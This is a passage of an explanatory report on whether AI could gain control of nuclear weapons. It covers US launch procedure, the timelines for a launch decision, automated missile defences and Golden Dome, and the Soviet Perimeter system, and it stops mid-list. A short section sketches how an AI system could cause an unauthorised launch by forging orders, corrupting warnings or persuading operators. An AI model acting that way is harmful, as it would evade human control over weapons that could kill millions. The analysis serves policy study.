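# Could AI Gain Control of Nuclear Weapons? From Automated Defence to Autonomous Launch

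## How does a nuclear launch order travel from warning to weapon?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications by which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s, and the growth of artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether a machine could come to control the weapons. A government could deliberately give a machine the power to launch (delegated control). People could keep the formal decision but follow the machine's output because they cannot or do not check it (de facto control). Or an AI system could gain the power to cause a launch without any government granting it (unauthorised control). Each would have to happen somewhere along the path a launch order takes, and the American path is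 the best documented.

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). The order goes to three kinds of delivery system: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, ballistic missiles aboard submarines, and bombers. The network connecting the president to these systems has more than 250 components, from satellites to telephone lines. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the network's governing requirement as "always/never". A genuine order must always get through, even after an attack has wrecked part of the network, and a weapon must never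 go off by accident or without the president's authority. These requirements conflict because each lock added to prevent unauthorised use could also block a genuine order.

### Detecting and assessing an attack

Suppose Russia fires ICBMs at the United States. Within about a minute, American satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. Their data travel automatically through ground stations to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning systems use fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate, as Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*.

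The operators have about three minutes to assess a possible attack. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the sequence minute by minute and puts their deadline at four minutes after launch, when they must report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, describes how analysts also weigh the international situation, since a lone blip means something different on a quiet day than during a war. A conference of officers then compares the warning with other intelligence.

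Officers assessing a possible attack must also confirm it with two kinds of sensor, a rule the military calls "dual phenomenology". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives the example of radar and infrared satellites, which work on different physical principles. A fault that causes an error in one is unlikely to cause the same error in the other. But the ground radars that watch for ICBMs, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, have a range of about 3,000 miles, and Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, estimates that they first detect a missile roughly ten minutes after launch. Until then, the only warning comes from the satellites. The two-sensor rule applies to the officers who assess the attack but not to the president, who could order a launch before the radars have detected anything.

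Even sensors that work perfectly cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one on a missile that can carry either, as Knight-Boyle points out. Blair expected that cruise missiles launched from submarines near the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

### The president's decision

If confidence is medium or high, staff bring the president and any advisers they can reach into a telephone or video conference. The head of Strategic Command describes the threat, sets out the possible responses and recommends one. A military aide who stays close to the president at all times carries the "football", a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can choose from the book, ask planners for something new if time allows, or wait. Officials may go back and forth between assessing the attack and weighing responses,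 and nobody presumes that a strike will follow, according to Chambers and colleagues, who dispute the common view that the process runs straight from warning to launch.

To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves to the command centre that the speaker is the president. It does not unlock the weapons, so the popular name "the nuclear codes" is misleading.

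### From the order to the missile

The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, which reaches the crews within seconds. According to Knight-Boyle, the message is only about 150 characters long and contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate it and codes that unlock the weapons.

Five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 silo missiles. On receiving the message, a crew opens a safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the message. The officers enter the number of the strike plan, which gives the missiles their targets, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the same moment. One officer cannot launch the missiles alone, and normally neither can one crew, because a launch takes the "votes" of two crews. This rule guards against both rogue action and refusal, since the missiles would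 still launch if three of the five crews declined to turn their keys. On a submarine, a launch reportedly needs four people, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives.

The unlocking codes open permissive action links (PALs), locks in or on a nuclear weapon that prevent arming or launch until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, and the navy, the last service to adopt them, finished in the 1990s. The most advanced American type takes a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after a series of wrong entries. Strategic Air Command ran the silo missiles in the Cold War and, according to one account, set their codes to eight zeros until 1977 for fear that the real ones would be missing when needed. The Air Force has disputed this account.

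After the keys turn, the missile steers itself, and nobody can recall or disarm it. The warhead can arm only after its sensors detect the acceleration, free fall and re-entry of a real flight, in that order.

Codes and two-person rules verify that an order is authentic, but not that the warning behind it was real. Launch officers have almost no information about why an order has come, and Knight-Boyle concludes that only the senior officers at the command centre and at Strategic Command know enough to question it. So if a false picture of an attack convinces the president and those few officers, the order will pass every later check, because it is authentic. Errors can also occur in transmission. Blair, a former missile launch officer, knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one.

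### Automated, AI and autonomous

Machines already detect the launch, plot the trajectory, predict the targets, transmit the message and fly the missile. People judge whether the attack is real, choose the response, authenticate the order and turn the keys. Arguments about changing this division of labour often go wrong because people confuse three terms.

An automated system carries out fixed rules without a person acting at each step, and it need not involve AI. An AI system, in the narrower sense used here, is software that learns its behaviour from data, such as the large language models behind chatbots. (Mishra and Reiner use the term more broadly, counting rule-based programs as a simple form of AI.) A fixed-rule program always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can check its rules line by line, but they can't inspect a learned system in quite the same way.

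Autonomy depends on who makes the choice, whatever the software. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. By these definitions, a simple fixed-rule weapon can be autonomous, while an advanced AI system that only labels satellite images is not an autonomous weapon. The directive's wording dates from January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

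The "loop" describes a person's role in the process. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), the Defense Department's 2012 wording places a human in the loop when a system must have "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless the person stops it, and with the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. Horowitz stresses that Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop for weapons in general, contrary to what many officials believe; the American commitment on nuclear weapons is a separate policy.

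Together, these terms define autonomous nuclear use as a nuclear launch or detonation that no person chose at the time and that happened because a machine determined that the conditions for it were met. The definition includes a fixed-rule computer launching a nuclear missile when it detects an explosion, but not a missile guiding itself for half an hour after a president has ordered its launch.

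### How many minutes remain for a decision

A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. The table follows Blair's timeline, which assumes that the president wants to launch the American silo missiles before the Russian warheads arrive.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rockets and relay the data | Machines |
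| By 4 | Warning teams report their confidence | People, using computers |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect advisers | People |
| 9–10 | Strategic Command briefs the president | People |
| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles; teams confirm the attack | Machines, then people |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | A person |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves identity | People |
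| 18–20 | The command centre formats and sends the order | People and machines |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate, unlock and launch | People |
| 22–27 | American silo missiles fly out | Machines |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | Machines |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire | People and machines |

The president has about seven minutes to decide whether to launch. Detection, assessment, notification and briefing take up the first ten minutes, and the first explosion comes at minute 27. Before then, the command centre needs about three minutes to record the order, check the president's identity and send it on, the crews need two, and the missiles need five to leave their silos. The president must therefore decide by minute 17.

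Other estimates fall on both sides of that figure. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. Much depends on whether the president waits for radar confirmation. On Blair's schedule, it may not arrive until minute 15, which would leave the president two minutes, close to Lewis's estimate.

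A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half the time, or about 15 minutes. The sequence in the table would then not fit, because it takes ten minutes before the decision and ten after it. If everyone moves as fast as the published estimates allow, it takes four minutes to detect and assess the attack, one to transmit the order and two to fire. That leaves eight minutes to find and brief the president, get a decision and authenticate it. If all the silo missiles have to be clear before impact, the five-minute fly-out leaves only three minutes for those steps, but finding and briefing the president alone can take six.

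That timeline assumes an attack on the missile silos, but a nearby submarine may be aiming at other targets. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that submarine missiles flying a flatter, faster path could hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, but would need manoeuvrable warheads to hit hardened targets. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome case for decision time, since a president who expects to be killed or cut off within ten minutes has a reason to act before then.

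### Launch on warning

This haste comes from one option, launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. American officials more often speak of "launch under attack", an overlapping term. The option exists mainly because silos are fixed at locations the enemy knows, while submarines at sea are hard to find and bombers can take off. In the last row of the table, the submarines start firing after the first Russian warheads have landed, which puts them at little disadvantage.

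Chambers and colleagues defend the option to launch under attack as a deterrent, because Russia has less reason to strike the silos if it cannot be sure of destroying the missiles before they launch. They add that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on the option, and that the pressure to use it would be high only in a massive strike on American nuclear forces, which they think extremely unlikely. Critics answer that the structure of the system matters more than the stated policy. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the analyst Tom Collina, quoted by Knight-Boyle, argue that American nuclear policy drives a president towards launching under attack. American warning systems have produced false alarms, and a missile fired because of one cannot be called back. The critics seem right about the time pressure, at least, since a president who wants to keep the option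 open has to decide within those few minutes, whatever the policy.

Faster machines are also attractive here. If software cut three minutes from assessment and briefing, the president would have ten minutes instead of seven. Giving up launch on warning would gain far more time by removing the deadline at minute 17, but the silo missiles might be destroyed. Chambers and colleagues considered this option and advised against it.

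### Russia, China and the United Kingdom

Other nuclear states publish much less. Russia also keeps silo missiles ready for launch on warning. By most outside accounts, the president's authorisation passes through the General Staff, which holds the codes that crews need, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send a launch order even if its leaders were dead. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which makes a hasty launch difficult. But the Pentagon reports that China is building the silos and warning satellites it would need for launch on warning.

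The United Kingdom can launch nuclear weapons only from submarines, so it has no silos to protect and much less reason to launch quickly. Only the prime minister can authorise their use, and the crew checks that an order is authentic. Each prime minister also leaves the captains a sealed letter of instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The weapons have no PALs, so a crew can physically fire them without a code from land. The safeguard against an unauthorised launch is that several crew members have to act together.

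## Where does automated defence end and autonomous nuclear use begin?

People make the main decisions in an American nuclear launch. In conventional air and missile defence, machines have been able to make the equivalent decisions since about 1980, because operators may have only seconds to respond, while a president has minutes.

### Defences that fire by themselves

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began fitting to ships in 1980 as a last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode it searches for targets, tracks them, determines whether each is a threat, fires, and checks whether it hit. A missile flying just above the waves appears over a ship's radar horizon roughly 25 kilometres away. It reaches the ship in 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, or in 28 seconds at three times that speed. The gun is effective only within about 1.5 kilometres,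 a distance the slower missile covers in five seconds and the faster one in less than two. A sailor could easily use up all of that time recognising the threat and pressing a button.

The Aegis system on American cruisers and destroyers works at longer range and has several modes. In the more manual ones, sailors approve each shot. In the automatic ones, sailors set rules in advance about things like a target's speed, altitude and heading, and the ship fires at any tracked object that fits them unless someone intervenes. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile defence, has semi-automatic and automatic modes. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for the think tank CNAS in 2017 that it was among the first American tactical weapons with "lethal autonomy".

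The same weapon can have a person in the loop or on the loop, depending on its setting. Crews choose the automatic setting when a person would have too little time to act, or when too many missiles arrive at once for anyone to handle one by one. If a person had to approve every shot in those conditions, some shots would never be fired.

Automated defences also make errors at machine speed. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

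### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles picked it up. The battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary of the inquiry, the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

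The British inquiry blamed several faults. The minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, listed the failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the wide criteria by which the Patriot's software classified anti-radiation missiles. The Cove, an Australian Army site, explains that the criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight happened to fit them. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode". Here, this meant that the battery was working without its full communications equipment and was largely cut off from other units, but the crew still fired the missile themselves.

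By the Pentagon's definitions, this crew was in the loop. But they had recently finished training, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide, according to FlightGlobal's report on the inquiries. They had almost no other information with which to check the symbol on the screen.

On 2 April, a Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down as it returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, instantly killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). Accounts differ on whether anyone approved the shot. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists it as approved by a person. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its autonomous weapons policy, says the order was only to ready the launchers, and the system fired because it was still in automatic mode.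 By his account, the officers thought they could still decide whether to fire.

Patriots also shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. Two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success overall but criticised how the army had used it. MIT Technology Review quotes the panel as saying that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought this design was right for heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles and many coalition aircraft were flying, so even a low error rate in identifying targets endangered friendly crews. SpaceNews reported that the panel wanted operators to have a greater role in choosing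 targets.

The army had reached a similar view by July 2003. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on a briefing, obtained by Government Executive, that recommended operating the batteries manually and acknowledged that earlier exercises had shown Patriot was poor at identifying aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this weakness had never received a robust fix.

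The ratio of real attacks to harmless objects matters even more for nuclear warning. No country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so every alarm of such an attack has been false. If that remains true, a system tuned to react quickly to a massive attack will be wrongly tuned for the conditions it operates in throughout its service.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would extend automated defence to the whole United States and put part of it in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the project's director, General Michael Guetlein, plans two stages. By 2028 the Pentagon would link existing systems to defend against small attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the national leadership. By 2035 it would add newer technologies, including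 directed energy such as lasers.

Most of this does not exist yet. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official's goal of an initial capability by summer 2028. The first large tests checked the command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported in August that twelve contenders to build interceptors in space had passed the first of four milestones, and flight tests start in 2027. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty for a shield that did everything Trump's order asked. Rosenberg's *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026) reports that the White House requested $5 billion in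 stopgap money in November, saying production could not continue without it.

The orbital part raises the sharpest question about automation, because in a large attack software would have to assign hundreds of interceptors to hundreds of missiles within seconds. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* describes the interceptor as "essentially a big bullet", and it carries no nuclear warhead. It can catch a rising missile only while the missile's engines burn, about three to five minutes for an ICBM, and only if its orbit brings it within range.

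Guetlein said in September 2026 that the command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that this description doesn't specify who changes the level of automation. Somebody has to decide that the threat has accelerated, and an adversary could learn what triggers the change. Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write and rehearse the rules before the first interceptor enters service.

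This issue came up in Congress in 1984. When President Reagan's science adviser discussed computer-triggered defences against rising missiles, Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision.

### Defensive missiles with nuclear warheads

Designers first combined automated defence with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Guidance was too crude to hit a bomber reliably, let alone a missile's warhead, so they gave interceptors nuclear warheads that could destroy a target without hitting it.

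BOMARC was a pilotless interceptor that the US Air Force deployed from 1959 and that Canada also adopted. It worked with SAGE, a network of large computers that collected radar data, tracked aircraft and calculated where an interceptor could meet them. Officers at a SAGE centre decided which aircraft were hostile and chose to launch a missile, but guidance and detonation were automatic. The computer steered the missile by radio until the missile's own radar found the target, and a fuse then set off the warhead. The warhead was nuclear, with a yield of roughly ten kilotons, except on some early missiles that carried a conventional one. The American warheads on missiles in Canada could be used only with the authority of both governments.

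Nike Hercules, which the US Army deployed from 1958, could carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The battery's officer gave the order to fire. Separate radars tracked the missile and its target, and a ground computer compared their positions, steered the missile and sent the signal to detonate. The missile destroyed itself if the guidance signal stopped, so the crew kept some control during the flight.

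These weapons came with pre-delegation, which is advance permission for subordinates to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower approved it for air defence in 1956, because Soviet bombers might have reached their targets before commanders could contact the president, and because the defensive weapons would have exploded in the air over or near North America. Commanders could then release these weapons against aircraft that met the criteria for a hostile attack. In Europe, American teams kept custody of the Nike Hercules warheads at allied batteries, whose crews needed an American release before using them.

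Missiles left defenders much less time than bombers did. Safeguard, the American system that defended silo missiles in North Dakota, became fully operational in October 1975, and the army started closing it within months. Its long-range Spartan interceptor carried a warhead of about five megatons to destroy incoming warheads in space with X-rays. The short-range Sprint, with a yield of a few kilotons, was launched once the warheads entered the atmosphere and had to reach them in about 15 seconds. Computers sorted the radar tracks, matched interceptors to warheads and guided them. People had to authorise the use of the nuclear weapons first, but the engagement was then too fast for them to consider each shot.

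The authority to release Safeguard's weapons formally came from the president. In the late 1960s, critics of missile defence argued that such a system could work only if the president delegated that authority in advance. The public record is less clear on whether presidents did so for Safeguard than on Eisenhower's permission for air defence.

Moscow still has a system of this type, A-135, which went on duty in 1995. It has a large radar north-east of the city and a computer complex that tracks incoming warheads and directs interceptors. By most outside accounts, it can run an engagement automatically once its officers switch it to combat mode. Russia has not published who may release the interceptors' warheads or whether any commander has advance permission to do so.

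The interceptors are probably still nuclear-armed. The Pentagon's 2019 Missile Defense Review counted 68 nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow, and the Federation of American Scientists has also included warheads for them in its estimates of the Russian arsenal. Some of the confusion arises because Russia has retired A-135's longer-range interceptors and has been developing a successor system that may use non-nuclear warheads. Outsiders cannot tell whether the warheads are kept on the missiles day to day or in storage nearby.

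### Autonomy after the launch

Two newer Russian weapons show why it helps to distinguish control of the launch from what the weapon does afterwards. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo the size of a small submarine, meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a nuclear warhead. President Putin presented both in 2018 as answers to American missile defence.

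Russia announced tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Days later Putin said that a submarine had released a Poseidon and that the Poseidon's reactor had started up. These are Russian claims about performance, and neither announcement described a weapon choosing whom to attack.

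An ICBM's path is mostly fixed once its engines stop, but a weapon that travels for many hours, or for days under water where radio hardly reaches, has to navigate and perhaps avoid defences without help. That much autonomy creates risks, because the weapon could get lost, break down or arrive after a war has ended. Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control specialist, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that American officials have worried about accidental use of Poseidon, Russia's nuclear torpedo. But if a Russian leader orders the launch against a chosen target, the nuclear use is not autonomous, even if the torpedo steers itself there.

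The answer changes if the weapon also chooses what to attack or when. In the same conversation, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, imagines a president approving a strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit the targets without separate approval. Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system works that way now. In such a strike, the president would have chosen nuclear war but not each detonation. A Poseidon that waited on the seabed and attacked if it lost contact with Moscow would go further, because nobody would be deciding to attack at that moment. Nothing in the two Russian announcements suggests that such a version exists.

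### Five questions that mark the threshold

The word "autonomous" covers all of these systems to some degree, so it cannot mark the threshold by itself. Five questions do better:

1. Who sets the trigger, meaning the conditions under which the system fires?
2. Who confirms that an attack is real?
3. Who orders fire?
4. Can a person stop it in time?
5. Is the warhead nuclear?

The table applies them to the systems above, with an American silo missile for comparison.

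| System | Sets the trigger | Confirms the attack | Orders fire | Can a person stop it in time? | Nuclear warhead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | Designers and crew | Machine | Machine | Often only by switching it off beforehand | No |
| Aegis, automatic | Crew, through preset rules | Machine | Machine | Yes, if someone spots the error quickly | No |
| Patriot, automatic | Designers and army | Machine | Machine | Sometimes | No |
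| Patriot in the Tornado case | Designers and army | Crew, relying on the machine | Crew | Yes, by holding fire | No |
| Golden Dome, as planned | Not settled in public | Increasingly machines | A person in peacetime, machines as the threat grows | Unlikely for each shot in a large attack | No |
| BOMARC with SAGE | Air-defence commanders | Officers, using computer tracks | Officers | Yes, before launch | Yes, in most versions |
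| Nike Hercules | Air-defence commanders | Officers, using radar | Battery officer | Yes, even briefly in flight | Yes, or conventional |
| Safeguard | Designers and army | Officers, then computers for each target | Officers release, computers fire | Mainly before release | Yes |
| A-135 | Russian military | Probably machines, once in combat mode | Not public | Not public | Probably |
| Poseidon and Burevestnik | Russian leadership | People | People | Before launch; afterwards not public | Yes |
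| US silo missile | President, using prepared plans | Officers, using sensors | President | Until the crews turn their keys | Yes |

Autonomous nuclear use begins when a machine both confirms an attack and orders a nuclear launch, and no person decides at the time to launch. The fact that people wrote the machine's rules doesn't show that a person made the choice, because people set the trigger in every row where the answer is public and would also set it for a computer built to destroy the world. The fourth question tests whether a supervisor "on the loop" can realistically intervene, since someone with only two seconds to press a stop button is, for practical purposes, out of the loop.

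Safeguard and A-135 come closest to autonomous nuclear use. Both were designed so that officers release nuclear weapons for a battle and computers then launch the individual missiles. How much the officers actually decide depends on what they know when they release the weapons. If they switch the system on in a crisis, before any missile has appeared, the computer's assessment that an attack has begun sets off the nuclear explosion.

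The five questions leave out an important difference in stakes. A nuclear interceptor launched on a false alarm explodes above the country it defends, which could kill people, damage electronics and blind radars, but does not destroy a foreign city. An offensive missile launched on the same false alarm starts a nuclear war. The old interceptors are therefore a precedent for connecting nuclear warheads to automatic fire control, but a much weaker one for letting a machine begin a nuclear strike.

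### The Pentagon's question to Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 shows how easily people can confuse these questions. The Pentagon was negotiating with the AI company Anthropic over the military use of its model Claude, which Anthropic would not allow in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would, hypothetically, refuse to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States.

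People familiar with the administration's side said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should call and check. Anthropic called that "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence. Albergotti dates the exchange to early December 2025, while *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, places it at a January meeting and describes the missile as an ICBM.

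The two sides' argument over missile defence is well established, since Michael later discussed it on the record. In a podcast covered by SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and said that Golden Dome needed AI. He also said that Anthropic had offered one exception for missile defence and another for drone swarms, but that the Pentagon could not work through exceptions because it could not predict every use for the next 20 years. His account is closer to Anthropic's version than the phone-call story is. What Amodei said in the meeting is still disputed.

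The missile in this hypothetical might be nuclear, but Claude would help to fire an interceptor, which is on the conventional side of the line under the fifth question. Michael argued for automating the interception because it takes place in space, against an object that is coming to hit you, and so carries little risk. That is a reasonable argument for an interceptor if the object really is an attacking missile, but it doesn't support letting a machine fire back at the country that launched it.

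Yet the reports used language that could describe either interception or nuclear retaliation. The Post wrote that speed could be critical to "detection and counterstrike", and SecurityWeek called the automated interception a "counterattack". A reader could easily conclude that the Pentagon had asked for an AI that retaliates with nuclear weapons. But in the same Post story, a senior defence official said that a human remained in the loop on all decisions to use nuclear weapons and that no policy to hand those decisions to AI was under consideration.

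Neither side has publicly explained what a large language model would do during an interception. Fire-control computers have steered interceptors for decades, and Claude might have helped with planning, software or sorting sensor data instead. Claude's role matters for judging reliability, because Amodei objected that current AI systems were not dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

### How a defence can still lead to nuclear use

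Some systems on the conventional side of the table are relevant to nuclear war. Missile defences and nuclear warning systems both detect incoming missiles, and they share some equipment. American infrared satellites alert both the officers who assess a nuclear attack and the crews of missile defences. Most of the ground radars that watch for ICBMs also track targets for interceptors.

Suppose that software combining these data creates a false track and the defence fires at it. Officers then see a warning on their screens and interceptors in the air, which look like two separate signs of an attack but came from the same error. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. The rule that two kinds of sensor must agree protects against a faulty satellite or radar, but not against a fault in software that processes the data from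 both. Keeping the nuclear warning path separate from Golden Dome's command software would reduce the danger, but it would sacrifice some of the integration the programme is meant to provide.

Another country can also misread an interception. An interceptor rising from Alaska towards a North Korean missile could fly in Russia's direction, and Russian officers would have to work out what it was. Interceptors in orbit increase the risk because they must fire while a rocket's engines are still burning, before anyone can be sure where it is going. An automated system might therefore destroy a satellite launcher or a test missile. In a crisis, Russia or China could take this for an attack on its forces and might suspect that a larger one was coming.

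A failure of the shield poses a different danger. A president who expected it to work would learn that it had missed only after much of the warning time had gone, leaving even fewer minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

However, a defence that works could make nuclear use less likely. A surprise attack on the leadership would leave a president the least time to respond, and Golden Dome's first stage is meant to stop such an attack. A president who trusted the defence to stop a few missiles could wait and see what happened. This is a good argument for defence against small attacks, even if the system is automated. The argument is much weaker for a large Russian strike, which could overwhelm the interceptors. Russia's response to American defences has also included the long-running nuclear weapons described above.

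### Three ways across

The three routes to machine control (delegated, de facto and unauthorised) would each affect the answers in the table differently.

Delegated control changes who gives the order to fire. Eisenhower's pre-delegation to air-defence commanders is a partial precedent. It shows that a president will give up the final decision when time is short enough, but he gave it to officers, who could doubt a report or hesitate. The Soviet Perimeter system came closer to giving that decision to a machine.

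Under de facto control, a person still gives the order to fire, but the machine in effect confirms the attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the formal power to refuse, but the symbol on the screen had largely determined their decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can produce the same result even when people have more time. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a case from the war with Iran in which an analyst using AI wrongly reported that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the error. Although people made every decision, the error still led to an operation against another nuclear power.

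Unauthorised control would not change the official answers, but an AI system could still cause a launch, for example by forging an order or corrupting the warning that leads to one. None of the systems in the table is a precedent for this, because each does only what its designers connected it to do, even when it acts by mistake. An AI system would have to get past the separate networks, codes and two-person rules that guard against an unauthorised launch, or persuade the people who operate them.

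## Why would a government let a machine launch, and has one ever done so?

Of the three routes to machine control, delegation is the only one that a government would take on purpose. There is no good public evidence that any government has done so. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, which entered service in January 1985. Soviet engineers designed a trigger that could have started a nuclear launch without anyone pressing a button, but former officials disagree about whether the military ever installed it.

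### The fear of losing Moscow

The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the period, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation" in the late 1970s. A decapitation strike kills the people who can order retaliation, so that the surviving missiles are not launched. NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, a few minutes' flight from Soviet territory. A 1980 American directive added to the fear, because press accounts of it suggested that the United States would target Soviet leaders early in a war.

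In the early 1990s a Pentagon contractor interviewed retired Soviet officials about these years. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a conversation with General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Soviet missile force's control systems, and Vitaly Katayev, who had worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee. Katayev reasoned that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. The Central Committee organised night shifts so somebody would always be on duty.

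Korobushin thought the Soviet Union had enough time to answer an attack launched from the United States. Satellites would detect the launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it at 14 minutes. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and the missiles there could be ready in 60 seconds. But somebody in Moscow had to be alive to give the order, and a missile from West Germany or a nearby submarine might land before anyone had confirmed it.

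### Rockets that carry an order

A launch order normally travels by cable and radio, and a nuclear attack could destroy both. Soviet engineers therefore built command rockets, which carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. Once in flight, the rockets would broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles. Korobushin said that their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for other Soviet missile silos. The United States had a similar system that used Minuteman missiles.

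On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) explained in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that this apparently ordinary test was an exercise of the new system. The first missile was a command rocket, and its signal launched the second.

Perimeter differed from the American system in how it dealt with the decision to send the rockets up. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped develop it, described the procedure to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. As Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, relates, the system made four checks in order:

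1. Had a senior official switched it on? In normal times it lay semi-dormant.
2. If so, had a nuclear weapon hit Soviet soil? A network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for explosions.
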